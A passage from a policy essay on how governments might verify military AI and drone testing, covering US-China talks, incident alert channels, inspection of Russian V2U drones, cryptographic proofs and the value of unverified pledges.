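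A government could invent testing procedures to show others, but its engineers would find it hard to answer follow-up questions consistently about procedures nobody follows. A government that described its real procedures would risk revealing which countermeasures its testers had never thought of.

The United States and China have begun official talks on AI, though apparently not on weapons testing. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation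 and competition* (2026).

That sounds close to sharing test procedures, but the wording fits commercial models much better than drones. Tests of whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon are of little use for checking whether a loitering munition can recognize a bus. They might be more relevant to decision support systems, since both armed forces adapt commercial language models for that purpose.

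Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The United States therefore has good reason to take part, though the PLA has equally good reason to say little.

On December 6, 2026, the PLA's air force held a seminar in Zhuhai on "unmanned intelligent technologies" for representatives of more than 30 countries. Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026) reports that an air force official called for policy communication, coordination on rules and "exchanges of experience". The seminar covered security governance and included a product display where guests could share experience in perception, modular design and low-cost development. That list doesn't include testing. The seminar was also partly marketing, since it took place on the eve of an air show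 where China sells drones. Even so, a foreign officer could cite the official's call for "exchanges of experience" when asking how the PLA tests retrained software.

### Notices and alerts

Governments could also notify one another before major trials. If Japan knows that 200 Chinese drones will fly off the coast on Tuesday, it is less likely to mistake them for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. China also gave the United States some notice before it fired a missile into the Pacific in 2024.

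A state that announces a trial in advance reveals where and when it will happen, but not its result, and gives its rival time to move ships and satellites into position to watch. The state could cheat by announcing routine flights and hiding the interesting ones, or by describing an autonomous swarm as remotely controlled. Advance notices would cover almost no tests on recorded video, because outsiders can't see them.

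Reporting incidents would reveal more about safety. In September 2026 the White House and China's State Council announced, in nearly identical statements, a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Public statements don't specify who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

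It is also unclear whether the channel covers weapons. Bessent described warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models. The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reports that the two armed forces were separately discussing better communication that month. If a Chinese drone struck an American destroyer, someone would have to decide quickly which channel to use.

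A channel is also useless if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from the American defense secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before they face an emergency. Officials who have handled minor alerts together would at least know whom to call.

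Governments can easily falsify incident reports. A government could blame a pilot for a software failure to protect the drone's reputation, or blame software for an attack that it had ordered. A Chinese commander who wanted to damage the destroyer without starting a war could conveniently blame a malfunction. The United States would have more reason to believe that explanation if China then grounded every drone of that type for a month, because China would have to give up the use of those drones to support a lie. China would lose the use of them even if the explanation were true, which is one reason a government might prefer not to report at all.

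### Watching a trial

Foreign observers could learn much more by watching a trial. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each used their own instruments to measure an underground nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. They wanted one number, the size of the explosion.

A drone's error rate is harder to measure because it depends on what the drone sees. A host that wanted to look careful could choose a clear day, an empty range and three tanks the software had seen before. Observers would need to choose some of the conditions themselves, for instance by parking buses and tractors where the host didn't expect them. They would also need to monitor radio signals, in case a hidden pilot was correcting the drone's mistakes.

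Even then, 300 flights without a mistake would only show that the failure rate was probably below 1 percent in those conditions, with the software installed that day. The host would also have revealed the drone's speed, range and how it approaches a target. It might reasonably refuse to let a potential enemy find out which decoys work.

A host government's reasons for hiding test results depend on what it has promised. If it has promised that its drones are reliable, it would hide failures, so observers should worry that the demonstration makes the drones look more reliable than they are. A government that has promised not to build drones that select their own targets could load worse software for the visit to hide that capability, so observers would learn very little from seeing a drone fly past a tank without attacking it.

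Publishing this kind of performance data may also lead rivals to cut more corners if it shows them they are close, as happens in some of the race models. Publishing the rules for a trial largely avoids that problem.

### Opening up a V2U

Suppose that, after a ceasefire, Russia and Ukraine agree that every V2U-type drone must have a radio link that lets a person approve or stop an attack. Inspectors from a neutral country visit a depot and choose some drones to take apart.

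| What inspectors check | What they would learn | How Russia could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Modem and antenna | Whether a person could contact the drone in flight | Remove or disconnect them after the visit |
| Onboard computer | Whether the drone could run recognition software | Little need to, since piloted drones can carry the same computer |
| Recognition software | Which objects it can identify | Install a simpler version before the visit |
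| Approval setting | Whether the software waits for a person, on that day | Change the setting before launch |
| Flight logs | What earlier drones did, if they survived to be inspected | Delete or edit the logs |

The modem is the easiest part to check. If inspectors chose 30 drones at random and found a modem in every one, the share without modems would probably be below about 10 percent. They would have to choose from the whole stock, though, and Russia could keep other drones in an undeclared depot.

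A modem shows that a person could have controlled the drone, but not that anyone would. A missing modem is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that the drone chooses its own target. Inspectors can easily confirm that the modem is missing by opening the drone, but they can't tell from any of the drone's parts whether its software will choose the target on its next flight.

Russia would reveal a lot in return. Inspectors could learn which foreign parts it can still buy, how the V2U drone navigates without satellites, and what the drone's software fails to recognize. Ukraine already learns much of this from wreckage, so Russia would lose less by showing a V2U than China would by showing a drone that no one has captured.

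### What technical work since 2021 offers

Cryptography could make some inspections less revealing. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a calculation is correct without disclosing the secret information used in it. In 2022 Daniel Kang and colleagues showed this was practical for a full-size image-recognition model.

To use such a proof, the PLA could first publish a digital fingerprint of a drone's recognition software, which would change if anyone altered the software. American testers would supply 3,000 pictures of buses, tractors and ambulances. The PLA would run the software on them and return a proof that the software with that fingerprint had mistaken none of them for a tank. The Americans would learn, without seeing the software, that it probably mistakes fewer than one in 1,000 pictures of that kind for a tank.

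Testers could abuse this by sending one batch of foggy pictures, then one of snowy pictures, until they found a weakness, so the PLA would want to limit the number of batches. A more serious problem is that the proof covers a program on a computer in Beijing, and the drones at sea may carry a different program.

Some chips can help with that by signing a report of the software they have loaded. But a drone's builder normally controls the keys that determine which software the chip accepts, and could add a second computer that never appears in the report. Inspectors would need to trust the chip, check the wiring and make sure nobody opened the drone afterwards.

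Much of the recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to oversee such work, including chip security features, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues say many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. But a V2U carries one small computer, and a developer can train its recognition software on a single workstation, so counting chips in data centers wouldn't help. Whistleblowers might help, since an engineer who removed the approval setting could report it.

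An older proposal, made by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann in 2013, is better suited to drones. Armed forces would keep a sealed record of every attack and use cryptographic codes to prevent later changes. A state accused of an autonomous attack could open the record of that attack alone to show that a person had been in control.

Spot checks could make this fairly effective. If one attack in ten had no genuine record and inspectors asked for the records of 30 attacks at random, they would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one such attack. They would need their own list of attacks, because the host could leave awkward ones off its list. Inspectors could tell from a genuine record that somebody pressed a button, but not whether that person had looked at the screen first.

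The commission's judgment is therefore somewhat out of date. A state could now prove much about how a particular program performs in a test, but it still has no reliable way to prove which program a drone will use in battle.

### Promises made and refused

So far, governments have made only promises that don't require inspection. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their public summaries. The promise doesn't cover drones or the software that might warn a president of an incoming attack, and neither country offered a way to check it. Checking would require examining launch systems, which both countries guard more closely than almost anything else.

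Russia does not appear to have made the same pledge, although an American official publicly urged it to in May 2024. Its nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin updated three days after the Lima meeting, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. On paper, that excludes a decision by a machine. But this is Russia's own rule about who holds authority, and Russia can change it without breaking a promise to anyone.

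Bessent has described a broader pledge by Xi and President Donald Trump, who met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then said AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

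These versions differ a great deal. A V2U attack on a gas station involves a military decision but is hardly a major military operation. Even the broadest version might allow it, because a person launched the drone and was therefore "involved". Both countries could probably keep the narrower promise without changing any of their weapons.

China's published account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", with no mention of military operations. Such summaries leave things out, so the omission doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. But an American official who later accused China of breaking the pledge would have no shared text to point to. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that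 neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

In February, the United States and China had both declined to sign a more detailed document at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its 20 nonbinding principles, which included robust testing, risk assessments, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. China had endorsed the first summit's declaration in 2023 but not the second in 2024, while the United States had endorsed both. The American refusal came a month after the Pentagon's strategy called testing rules a possible "blocker", but it may have had more to do with poor relations with European allies than with testing.

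The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules, with two years to draw up a text, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced organizers to cancel some formal meetings.

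All 128 parties to the weapons convention must agree on the result of the talks, so any one of them can block it, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). That makes inspections very unlikely. Russia already objects to "reliability" as an international standard and would presumably object to foreigners measuring it. A nonbinding exchange of test procedures has a better chance, because a government could decline to answer questions it disliked.

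A deal between the two strongest AI powers might be easier to reach. In a lecture in Beijing on June 30, 2026, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, called a global convention unrealistic for now. He suggested a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define, and wanted the United States and China to discuss it (Yang 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at the same event that the two countries should lead in making rules. Scientists might well agree on a threshold, such as drones that attack people without a radio link, but inspectors would then face the same trouble as at the V2U depot.

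### Are unchecked promises worth having?

Skeptics argue that a promise without checks constrains only the states that intend to keep it. Their best example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then violated by secretly building the largest biological weapons program in history. The United States had already given up its own program. A similar promise about drones could leave a careful army waiting for a pilot's approval while its enemy's drones attacked immediately. It could also make the careful side complacent if its analysts treated its enemy's signature as evidence of testing.

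Unverified promises have sometimes worked better. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The two countries withdrew thousands of them. The United States later complained that Russia hadn't done everything it promised, but most of the cuts took place. Both governments wanted to get rid of many of these weapons anyway, which probably explains much of the success.

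The commission accepted in 2021 that a pledge to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans could not be verified, but thought it could still be stabilizing.

How much an exchange helps depends on whether careless states would find it harder to take part than careful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 60 percent chance that a rival will field a drone early. The rival then agrees to have its engineers explain their test procedures and answer questions. If a careful state would agree 60 percent of the time and a careless one 30 percent, the analyst should lower the estimate to:

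(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.43

In the two-state game, a state that feared being left behind would field early if it put the chance above 50 percent. After this exchange, it would test instead, even though the exchange proves nothing about any particular drone. If the analyst had started at 90 percent, the estimate would fall only to about 82 percent, and the state would still field early.

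The exchange would have no effect if a careless state were as likely to agree to it as a careful one. Statements in favor of human control have roughly this problem, because they are easy to make, and China, Russia and the United States have all made them in some form. Detailed questions are better because they take work to answer falsely. For example, an engineer who has run the trials can explain how the system performed in snow, which an official who has only read the regulations probably can't do.
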